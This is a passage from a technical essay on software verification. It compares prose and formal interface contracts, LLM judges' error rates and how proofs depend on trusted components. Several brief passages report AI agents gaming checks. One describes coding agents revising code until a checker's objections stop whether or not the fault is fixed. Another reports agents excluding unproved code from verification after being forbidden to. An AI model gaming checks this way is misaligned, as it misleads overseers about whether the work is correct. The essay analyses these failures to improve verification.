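The instructions were designed to create conflict, so the experiment exaggerates how often agents would clash. The single agent also saw the setup code. Chacón Sartori attributes about 11 percentage points of the gap to this extra information and 16 to the division of labour. Even so, detailed prose reduced the clashes but did not eliminate them, and they arose at internal interfaces that a user of the class would never see.

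### Implication, coverage, frames and induction

Besides agreement on meaning, the rule requires the guarantee at each interface to imply the assumption. Whether one formula implies another doesn't depend on who checks it or how often, but an LLM's verdict can depend on both. Bouras and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a short program with a wrongly indented line and collected 60 answers to six differently worded prompts. The model found the bug in 35% of the answers. Current models are steadier. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models from late 2026 compared short programs with written requirements. The verdict changed in 88 of 3,341 cases (2.6%) when the same request was sent twice.

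Implication is also transitive, so if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, however long the chain. Close agreement between sentences is not transitive. A judge could reasonably accept "recent prices" from one module as meeting another's need for "current prices", and then accept "current prices" as meeting a checkout's need for "the price at this moment". The checkout could then receive last night's prices.

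The implication must hold in every state, including those nobody thought of. "Returns the position of the product in the list" doesn't cover a product that isn't in the list. A reader can miss this by picturing only the usual case, but the same omission in a formal contract would make the proof of `find` fail, because no r satisfies a[r] = 4 when 4 isn't in a.

LLM reviewers are often good at checking unusual cases, though. Farrag examined programs that had passed their tests but that at least one LLM reviewer had rejected, and found 39 more defective programs. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them. Many of the defects appeared only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer a variable can hold. LLM review can therefore find defects in states that tests miss, but it doesn't guarantee finding them all.

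Prose contracts also tend to leave out what a module must not change, because people assume, for example, that looking up a product doesn't reorder the list. The version of `find` that moves each product it finds to the front still "returns the position of the product in the list", but it breaks the price lookup. Leaving out the frame condition is safe in Dafny, where a method without one may not change any existing object, but the author of a prose contract has to remember to add "and changes nothing". An LLM then has to judge whether the function and everything it calls obey that condition. Li and Song don't describe any record in NLForge, their checker for C programs, of everything a function may change.

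When modules depend on each other, the rule needs an induction in which each step preserves exactly the same claim. Suppose two functions call each other in turn to add up 1,000 prices, and each rounds its price to a whole cent. Under each contract, if the running total is about right before the call, it is about right afterwards. Any judge would approve both contracts, because each call adds an error of at most half a cent, but after 1,000 calls the total can be off by $5.

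A formal claim would have to state how large the error can be. "The total is off by at most half a cent" fails at the second step, but "after n calls, the total is off by at most n/2 cents" holds at every step and shows that the error can grow. Repeating the summaries until they stop changing, as NLForge does, wouldn't help, because every round would produce the same sentence.

### Which contracts have to match reality

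In a fully formal chain, a wrong interior contract makes a proof fail, so it can't cause a false acceptance. Only the top-level contract, the assumptions about the program's surroundings and the trusted base have to match reality.

The contract between `find` and `price` isn't on that list. Nobody has to decide whether positions should start at 0 or 1, because the proofs succeed only if the two modules fit together. This matters because the shop owner couldn't answer that question. The owner asks for a product's price and never mentions positions, so even a careful comparison of the top-level contract with the request can't reveal the mistake.

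When contracts are written in prose, every interior contract adds a place where two readers can understand a sentence differently, so a program with 100 interfaces has 100 more such places. No later step is certain to detect the difference. The program's tests may catch the resulting error, but then the assurance comes from the tests.

Formal chains have one exception, the stub, which is a contract that the verifier assumes without checking any code. Someone writes a stub when a library function comes without a proof, as it often does. Suppose the shop uses a library version of `find` that counts from 1, but the stub states that it counts from 0. Every proof succeeds, yet customers see the wrong prices. A stub is therefore an assumption about the program's surroundings, even if the function is in the middle of the program. A contract that has only been tested by a fuzzer is also such an assumption.

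A tool can list all the stubs in a formal program, however, so developers can test those functions more heavily, but there is no comparable list of the sentences that two authors read differently. NLForge also needs stubs, for functions such as `malloc`, so its chains have both weaknesses. A single prose link in an otherwise formal chain acts like a stub, because the proofs on either side rely on someone's reading of it.

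### How small error rates add up

Suppose that each interface has a 1% chance of being faulty and passing the check anyway. If a program has 100 interfaces and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one faulty interface passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Formal composition avoids Dijkstra's calculation about large programs, but prose brings it back.

The 1% combines two rates: how often an interface is faulty, and how often the checker misses a fault. Farrag's reviewers accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when they had to give only a verdict. HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 6.4% of faulty contest programs. If one interface in ten were faulty and LLMs judged interfaces as well as they judged those programs, the results would be:

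| Share of faults missed | Wrongly passed, per interface | At least one among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6.4% | 0.64% | 47% |
| 10% | 1% | 63% |

At the lowest rate, a program with 1,000 interfaces would again have a 63% chance of at least one wrongly passed interface. These figures are rough, since both measured rates come from short programs that the LLM could read in full. A mismatch between two sentences may be harder to spot.

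The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. With a 1% chance at each of 100 interfaces, a program has one wrongly passed interface on average either way. But if all the errors had the same cause, 1% of programs would have 100 wrongly passed interfaces and the rest would have none. If errors never occurred together, every program would have exactly one. The chance that a program has at least one can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Shared causes lower that chance, but they increase the number of wrongly passed interfaces in the programs that have any.

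Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Three independent judges that each miss 5% of faults would all miss only one fault in 8,000. But if 2% of faults mislead every judge, at least 2% will go undetected however many judges are added.

LLMs that work from the same text share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that various coding agents had written from one specification for a missile-defence decision. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

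Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members were wrong on each of those inputs.

LLM judges have similar problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs with specialised grading models that score work against written criteria, and reports that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even across vendors. Looking for contradictions between judges won't reveal a consistent shared error, because such an error produces no contradiction (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). If two judges both assume that `find` counts from 0, their agreement doesn't show that the assumption is correct.

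### Retrying until the checker agrees

A coding agent that fails a check usually tries again. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 5% of faulty attempts. If the agent makes 20 faulty attempts and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Retries are hard to avoid because LLM judges also reject correct code. Farrag's reviewers rejected 3.7% of the correct programs, even after Farrag removed those that turned out to be defective. At that rate, the checker has a 98% chance of rejecting at least one interface in a program with 100 correct ones. Developers then need some way to try again or overrule the checker.

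Some attempts will be correct, of course. Let q be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that the checker passes a correct attempt and f the chance that it passes a faulty one. If the agent continues until an attempt passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is faulty is

(1 − q) f / ((1 − q) f + q s).

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong modules (f) and 95% of correct ones (s), an accepted module has a 5% chance of being wrong when the agent gets it right half the time. That chance rises to 32% if the agent succeeds once in ten attempts and to 84% if it succeeds once in a hundred. The errors that the checker misses are therefore concentrated in the hardest modules.

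In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect using ordinary unit tests as the checker and stricter tests to judge correctness. More attempts can't lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so accuracy reaches a ceiling regardless of how much compute is used. Weaker models had a lower ceiling. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a sound proof checker, f is 0, so extra attempts take time but can't lead to a false acceptance as long as the contract stays fixed.

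Shared errors can raise or lower the 64%. If the checker has a fixed blind spot and the agent repeats the same fault, all 20 attempts get the same verdict, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%. But an agent that reads the checker's objections can revise the code until the objections stop, whether or not the fault is gone, which could raise the chance above 64%.

Rejected code can pass a second review without being changed. Farrag had second verdicts for 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 28 of those verdicts were acceptances. Many of the programs that reviewers rejected despite this label turned out to be defective, so a process that stops at the first acceptance can let faulty code through.

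### Moving the gap

A defender of natural-language contracts can reply that formalization only moves the gap, since a formal top-level contract may itself misstate the request. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, accepts that this can happen. He calls the question of whether a specification fits its purpose "entirely separate" from whether the program meets the specification, and expects that a programming language can do little about the former.

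The reply is right about the top-level contract, where prose even has an advantage because the owner can read it and object. But the reply doesn't support using prose inside the program. If the interior contracts are formal, the gap lies at the top-level contract and the stubs, where people can concentrate their checks. Prose interior contracts leave the gap at the top and add another at every interface.

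### Living with a measured error rate

For much software, a low error rate is enough. A shop that can refund a customer may prefer a check that misses 1% of faults to a proof that takes much more work, particularly if the proof's top-level contract might be wrong.

However, a measured error rate is an average over programs like those tested, and very low rates are hard to establish. Suppose the chance of wrongly passing at least one of 100 interfaces must be no more than 1%. The chance of wrongly passing each interface must then be no more than about 0.01%. If one interface in ten is faulty, the checker can miss at most 0.1% of the faulty ones. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,000 faulty interfaces without a miss. A new model, or an agent that learns what the checker accepts, could make the result obsolete.

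The measurement also depends on knowing which programs are correct. Farrag's reviewers at first appeared to reject 10.6% of correct programs. Counterexamples then exposed defects in 79 programs labelled correct, and the figure fell to 3.7% after Farrag corrected the labels. A rate for prose contracts would be even harder to measure, because people would first have to agree on what each contract means.

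### Typed records and controlled English

Types can make part of a contract's meaning precise. If `find` returned a "position counted from 1" and `price` accepted only a "position counted from 0", a compiler could reject the call, which it couldn't do if both used plain integers. NLForge's records have typed fields, but Li and Song let the LLM decide what to write in many of them.

*AECP* (2026) describes a similar method for teams of coding agents. One agent declares a module's interface, and a program generates placeholder modules from it so that the other agents can start work. The program rejects finished code if it provably departs from the declaration, and when an interface changes, it makes the affected agents revisit it. This catches wrong names, mismatched types and outdated versions. But if both modules declare only an integer called "position", the program can't check whether they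 start counting from the same number.

Controlled English goes further by allowing only sentences of a fixed form. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, present a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, use the example of a collision warning, which FRET divides into these fields:

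| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | In flight mode |
| Condition | When horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 |
| Component | The aircraft |
| Timing | Within 3 seconds |
| Response | Satisfy warning_alert |

Conrad and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that a run satisfies a sentence in this language exactly when it satisfies the formula FRET generates from it. Each sentence therefore has the same meaning for every reader and tool.

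The formal meaning FRET gives a sentence may differ from what its writer intended. In the proved definition, "within 3 seconds" requires no warning if flight mode ends before the three seconds are up. A sentence without a timing means "eventually", although its writer may have meant "immediately". FRET offers explanations, diagrams and simulations to help users notice such differences. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the industrial partner in an aircraft engine controller project found the controlled sentences "much more clear" than the original ones.

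Errors can enter when users link each name in a requirement to a variable in the code. If the distances in the requirement are in feet and someone links them to variables in metres, the proof can succeed for a warning zone more than three times as wide as intended. *FRETting about Requirements* also notes that the language lacked "for all" and "there exists", so at that time it couldn't express that a product is absent from a list of arbitrary length.

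FRET's hierarchy of requirements doesn't provide composition either. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) explains that users can arrange requirements as parents and children, but these links have no logical meaning. Satisfying every child requirement therefore may not ensure the parent, so someone has to prove separately that the children imply it.

Controlled English can restore soundness because it is a formal language that looks like prose. The query language for Ansible by Councilman and colleagues works on the same principle. In both, writers lose the freedom that makes ordinary prose attractive, including being able to write "first name" without defining it.

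### Waiting for stronger models

Stronger models make fewer errors. When Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Fewer rejections mean fewer retries. In a separate trial, a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones.

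Even with that perfect score, the checker's true miss rate could be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, if one interface in ten were faulty, the checker would pass at least one faulty interface in 21% of programs with 100 interfaces. Adding a second model as a checker may also help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors than weaker ones did, and that models from the same developer also shared more errors.

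Ambiguity is partly a different problem, because "position" has two legitimate meanings however well a model reads. A strong model could notice this and ask which one is meant. The older models that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested were poor at detecting ambiguity. Only about half of the requirements they flagged were ambiguous, which is no better than flagging every requirement in a set where half are ambiguous. Current models may be much better, but they still have to notice the ambiguity at every interface.

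A model could also settle the matter by reading the code of `find`. That would often work, and for a small program it may be the best check available. But the model would then be checking `price` against `find`'s code instead of `find`'s contract. Doing this throughout a large program would remove the main benefit of composition, which is that nobody has to examine the whole program at once.

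## Stating what has been shown when the evidence is mixed

For most real programs, the evidence of correctness is mixed. Developers may have proofs for some modules, tests for others and only an LLM's opinion on the rest, and nearly every program uses outside libraries. The label "formally verified" hides these differences. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people use the label to mean many different things and that systems with it can still have bugs. It is more useful to state the evidence for each link between the request and the running program.

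### Choosing a treatment for each module

Suppose the shop's price lookup has grown to four modules:

```
(a, p) := load(file)
r := find(a, k)
if r ≠ -1 then return price(p, r)
else return notFound(k)
```

`load` uses an outside library to read the product numbers and prices from a spreadsheet. `notFound` writes a message that should be clear to customers. How the developers decide to check each module depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can state the property formally, and how many other modules rely on it.

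When a failure could do serious harm, it can be worth proving even the tools correct. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose engineers use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its transformations preserve a program's meaning. They avoid the compiler's unproved extensions. A shop that can refund its customers has less reason to go that far, but proofs also take less work than they used to. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a language with its own verifier. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. This is a single comparison, but if proofs generally took this little work, many more modules would be worth proving.

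Some properties are hard to state formally. In Philipp's collection, the agents proved that the hash functions and the AES cipher compute what their specifications require, because the mathematics was simple enough to model. For the network protocols, they proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. The rest of the evidence had to come from published test data and trial connections to independent programs. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the session keys. Every proof succeeded, and the bug appeared only when OpenSSH, an independent program, couldn't exchange encrypted data with the agent's code. Any line marked "proved" therefore has to include the property that was proved.

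The number of dependents matters because one false guarantee can undermine the proof of every caller that assumes it. A small function with a hundred callers may be worth proving correct even if each failure would do little harm.

In the shop, `find` and `price` are easy to specify and every displayed price depends on them, so the developers prove both correct. They test `load` because the spreadsheet library has no proof. No formula captures "clear to customers", so an LLM judges `notFound`.

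### How an unproved module changes the claim

If the developers have only tested the module that should deliver an interior contract A, then A becomes an assumption of the whole program. With several such modules, the claim about the program's guarantee G becomes

(A1 and A2 and … and An) implies G.

In the shop, the proofs of `find` and `price` assume that `load` ensures a is sorted and |a| ≤ |p|. If either condition is false, the proofs are still valid but guarantee nothing about the price a customer sees.

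Such an assumption is easy to overlook because the verifier reports success. Philipp's software gets random numbers and network data through wrappers that the agents excluded from proof, so the wrappers' contracts are stubs. Such exclusions are sometimes necessary, but the agents also used them in many other places after Philipp forbade them to assume what they had failed to prove. Someone therefore has to review the list of exclusions as well as the verifier's result.

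If each assumption Ai fails with probability at most ei, then G fails with probability at most e1 + e2 + … + en, whether or not the failures are independent. But developers seldom know the ei for the inputs a program will receive in use. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a report that lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. They deliberately leave out an overall trust score because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence.

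Developers can sometimes remove an assumption without proving the module behind it. After `load` returns, a short proved function could check that `a` is sorted and that there are enough prices, and stop the program if either check fails. The verifier could then rely on both facts, whatever `load` did. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) uses the same idea for AI-made designs, which enter the workflow only if a deterministic check accepts them. The check must be sound but need not be complete.

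Another option is to isolate the unproved code. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system with an unverified network driver, written with Claude's help. The driver runs in a separate compartment enforced by seL4, a small operating-system kernel with its own proofs, so the verified part doesn't depend on the driver. But the paper lists the compartment layout among its trust assumptions. Isolation replaces an assumption about a whole driver with one about a configuration file, which is much easier to review.

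### Assumptions that no module discharges

Even if every module has a proof, other assumptions remain. The contract must match the request, outside callers must use the program as the contract assumes, and the underlying machine and tools must work correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, advises readers to understand a proof's basic assumptions "because this is where fault can still occur".

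The no-crash proofs that Anthropic and Theorem produced for 123 open-source libraries come with several such conditions:

| Condition of the proofs | What they don't cover |
|---|---|
| A particular compiled program for RISC-V processors | The same source code compiled for another processor or with other settings |
| One thread, with all libraries built in | Programs that do several things at once or load libraries as they run |
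| A model of Linux and a fixed memory budget | Behaviour of real Linux that the model lacks |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The entry points of existing fuzz tests | Other functions, and other ways of calling the same ones |

EconoTimes adds that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The size limit is the easiest to relax, because the researchers can regenerate the specification with a higher limit and repeat the proof. The limit still matters because some of the bugs Claude found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

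The restriction to existing entry points leaves out the most. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small library that lets a program open a byte stream, read it in pieces and close it. Each read should stop at the end of the stream, but the code limits a request to the stream's total length instead of the bytes remaining. On a 64-byte stream, a first read of 40 bytes works and leaves 24. A second read of 40 passes the check because 40 is less than 64, and it reads 16 bytes past the end. The library's fuzz test opens a stream, reads only once and closes it, so a proof that the test never crashes is valid but misses the bug.

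In effect, that proof has an unwritten precondition that callers read only once. Lim and colleagues found that fuzz tests for 29 of the libraries call 22.1% of the functions on average. The tests call 58% of the functions in the compression library zlib and 6.5% of those in cJSON, which reads the JSON data format.

Lim and colleagues also had LLM agents write replacement tests that turn the input into any legal sequence of calls, and checked the tests by hand. A proof about such a test would cover every caller that follows the library's rules. The new tests call 89.3% of the functions on average, but they are harder to prove because the prover needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant would be that the position never passes the end of the stream. They released the tests as open challenges for others to prove.

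Other groups have already gone beyond RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V ones. (Zellic sells security audits.) In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of ARM machine code for the messaging app Signal's library. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on specifications and a processor model that users have to trust, and these total about 26,000 lines, which is still a lot for a person to read.

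### When the trusted base fails

A failure in the trusted base can affect a program whose proofs are all valid. The compression program lean-zip has a proof that decompression restores the original data. It is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to reserve memory and read files.

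To store n bytes, the Lean 4 runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum is a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field can trigger this bug, which was in every version up to April 2026.

The agent also made lean-zip crash with a ZIP file whose header listed a size of several exabytes. The code that reads ZIP headers had no proofs, and it requested that much memory without comparing the listed size with the size of the file. A statement with a line for each module would have shown that this code was unproved. The overflow is harder to anticipate because it lies below all the modules.

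The trusted base is also smaller for checking a proof than for running the program. In Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting only the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, and that several independent checkers exist. This covers whether the theorem is true, but a user who runs the compiled program also relies on the compiler and runtime, so a statement of what has been shown should list the compiler and runtime separately from the kernel.

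One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program instead of its source code. *SafeJIT* (2026) takes this approach, so its trusted base excludes the C compiler and the linker, and it also verifies the standard C library. A memory-safety proof of this kind for lean-zip would have had to cover the runtime, and it would have failed because of the overflow.

The proof then depends on a model of the processor, which can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a bug in its RISC-V model that was found and fixed during the verification of a small operating system. It also relies on custom models of devices such as the disk, which could only be tested.

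Tests are therefore useful even when there is a proof. *Keel* (2026), about a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, explains that fuzzing can't strengthen a proof but does test what the proof relies on, such as the compiler and real memory. Its fuzzers ran about 64 million altered inputs without a crash. Code just outside the proof also needs tests. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built a checker that passed verification even though the code reporting its result could print the wrong verdict.

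### A proved model and the running code

Sometimes the proof is about a translation of the program rather than the program itself. An LLM can read a program in an ordinary language such as TypeScript, write a version of it in Lean and prove theorems about that version. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification, warn that the Lean version is the LLM's interpretation of the code. It may leave out an error path, and the proofs will still succeed.

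The same could happen in the shop. Suppose the running program is in Python and lacks the guard between `find` and `price`, so it returns the last price in the list for a product that doesn't exist. An LLM that translates it into Dafny might add the guard, because the program obviously needs one. Dafny then proves the translation correct, but the Python program still shows customers the wrong price.

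Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the model published with the Raft protocol, which passed every check despite having little to do with etcd's code. Nearly all the formal models generated by frontier LLMs had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% on conformance to the real code.

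Proofs about an LLM-written model of a program can still be a good way to find bugs. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, an Anthropic engineer got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But for claims about the program itself, they recommend translating it mechanically, following a defined meaning of the source language. If a translation rule is wrong, correcting it fixes the translation of every program that uses it. Running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the outputs takes less work, but it catches only some differences and can't rule out others.

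This gap is smaller when the verifier works on the same code the compiler uses, as Verus does with Rust. The statement should therefore specify whether the proof is about the program or a translation of it and, if it is about a translation, how the two were compared.

### PDD Kit and its receipts

Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026), in *PDD Kit*, present a prototype that produces a record of this kind. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built it with Microsoft Research. PDD stands for proof-driven development, and the process starts with people:

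1. The team states what it wants in plain language, for example "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
2. An AI agent reads the code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask and records the answers in an "intent artifact". This also marks which parts the team will have to take on trust.
3. Two reviewers approve it.
4. The agent turns the parts that it can formalise into Verus contracts. The other parts become informal specifications with tests.
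5. Verus checks the proofs, the tests run, and an LLM looks for gaps. Gaps in the code go back to the coding agent, and contradictions in the specification go back to the team.
6. The finished change arrives with receipts that state which kind of verification each result rests on.

Reviewers thus read the intent and the receipt instead of every line, which focuses their attention on the top-level contract. But they approve plain language, so a mistake in the agent's translation into Verus could still go unnoticed. Lavaee and colleagues also present their chart of how review time would shift as an illustration, not a measurement.

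### A sample statement for the price lookup

A statement for the shop could begin with the main claim: "For every product number in the list, the program returns the price at the same place in the price list. For any other number, it returns a message." The evidence, with invented test counts, might be:

| Link | Evidence | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The contract matches the request | Tested | 20 examples, with answers confirmed by the owner |
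| `load` returns a sorted product list and at least as many prices | Tested | 500 old spreadsheets |
| `find` meets its contract | Proved | For every sorted list and every product number; changes nothing |
| `find` supplies what `price` needs | Proved | With the guard, and if `load` returns enough prices |
| `price` meets its contract | Proved | For every valid position |
| The whole program meets its contract | Proved | If `load` does its part |
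| The message is clear to customers | Judged by an LLM | One model, asked once |
| Prices and products are in the same order | Assumed | The owner maintains the spreadsheet |
| The web page shows the returned price | Tested | 50 products |
| The verifier, compiler, runtime and machine work correctly | Assumed | Versions listed with the program |

The table shows whom each mistake could hurt. If the LLM misjudged the message, a customer may be confused, but prices stay the same. If the spreadsheet lists its prices in the wrong order, customers pay the wrong amount. The proved check after `load` would change the second line to "proved, or the program stops". No check could do this for the order of the prices, because nothing in the two lists shows which price belongs to which product.

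For each line marked "tested", the statement should also list who wrote the tests. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. An AI verifier that had not built the services caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another company brought no further gain.

Now suppose that the contract of `price` exists only in prose: "takes a position in the list and returns the price there". Three lines change:

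| Link | Formal contract | Prose contract |
|---|---|---|
| `find` supplies what `price` needs | Proved | Judged by an LLM |
| `price` meets its contract | Proved | Judged by an LLM |
| The whole program meets its contract | Proved, if `load` does its part | Not proved |

The proof of `find` still holds, and since `find` contains most of the code, the developers could truthfully report that they had proved most of the program. But they no longer have a proof of the claim that customers care about.

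The developers could regain a conditional proof by writing a formal stub for `price` with the guarantee v = p[i]. The verifier would then prove the whole program again, and the statement would have one more line: "`price` behaves as the stub describes: judged by an LLM." If `price` counts from 1, that line is false, and customers see the wrong prices.

For a function as short as `price`, it would be easier to turn the stub into a real contract and prove it. If `price` belonged to an outside library without source code, the developers could run the program on every product in the current spreadsheet and compare the results with the owner's price list. This would expose the counting error, but they would have to repeat the comparison for every new spreadsheet and every new version of the library.
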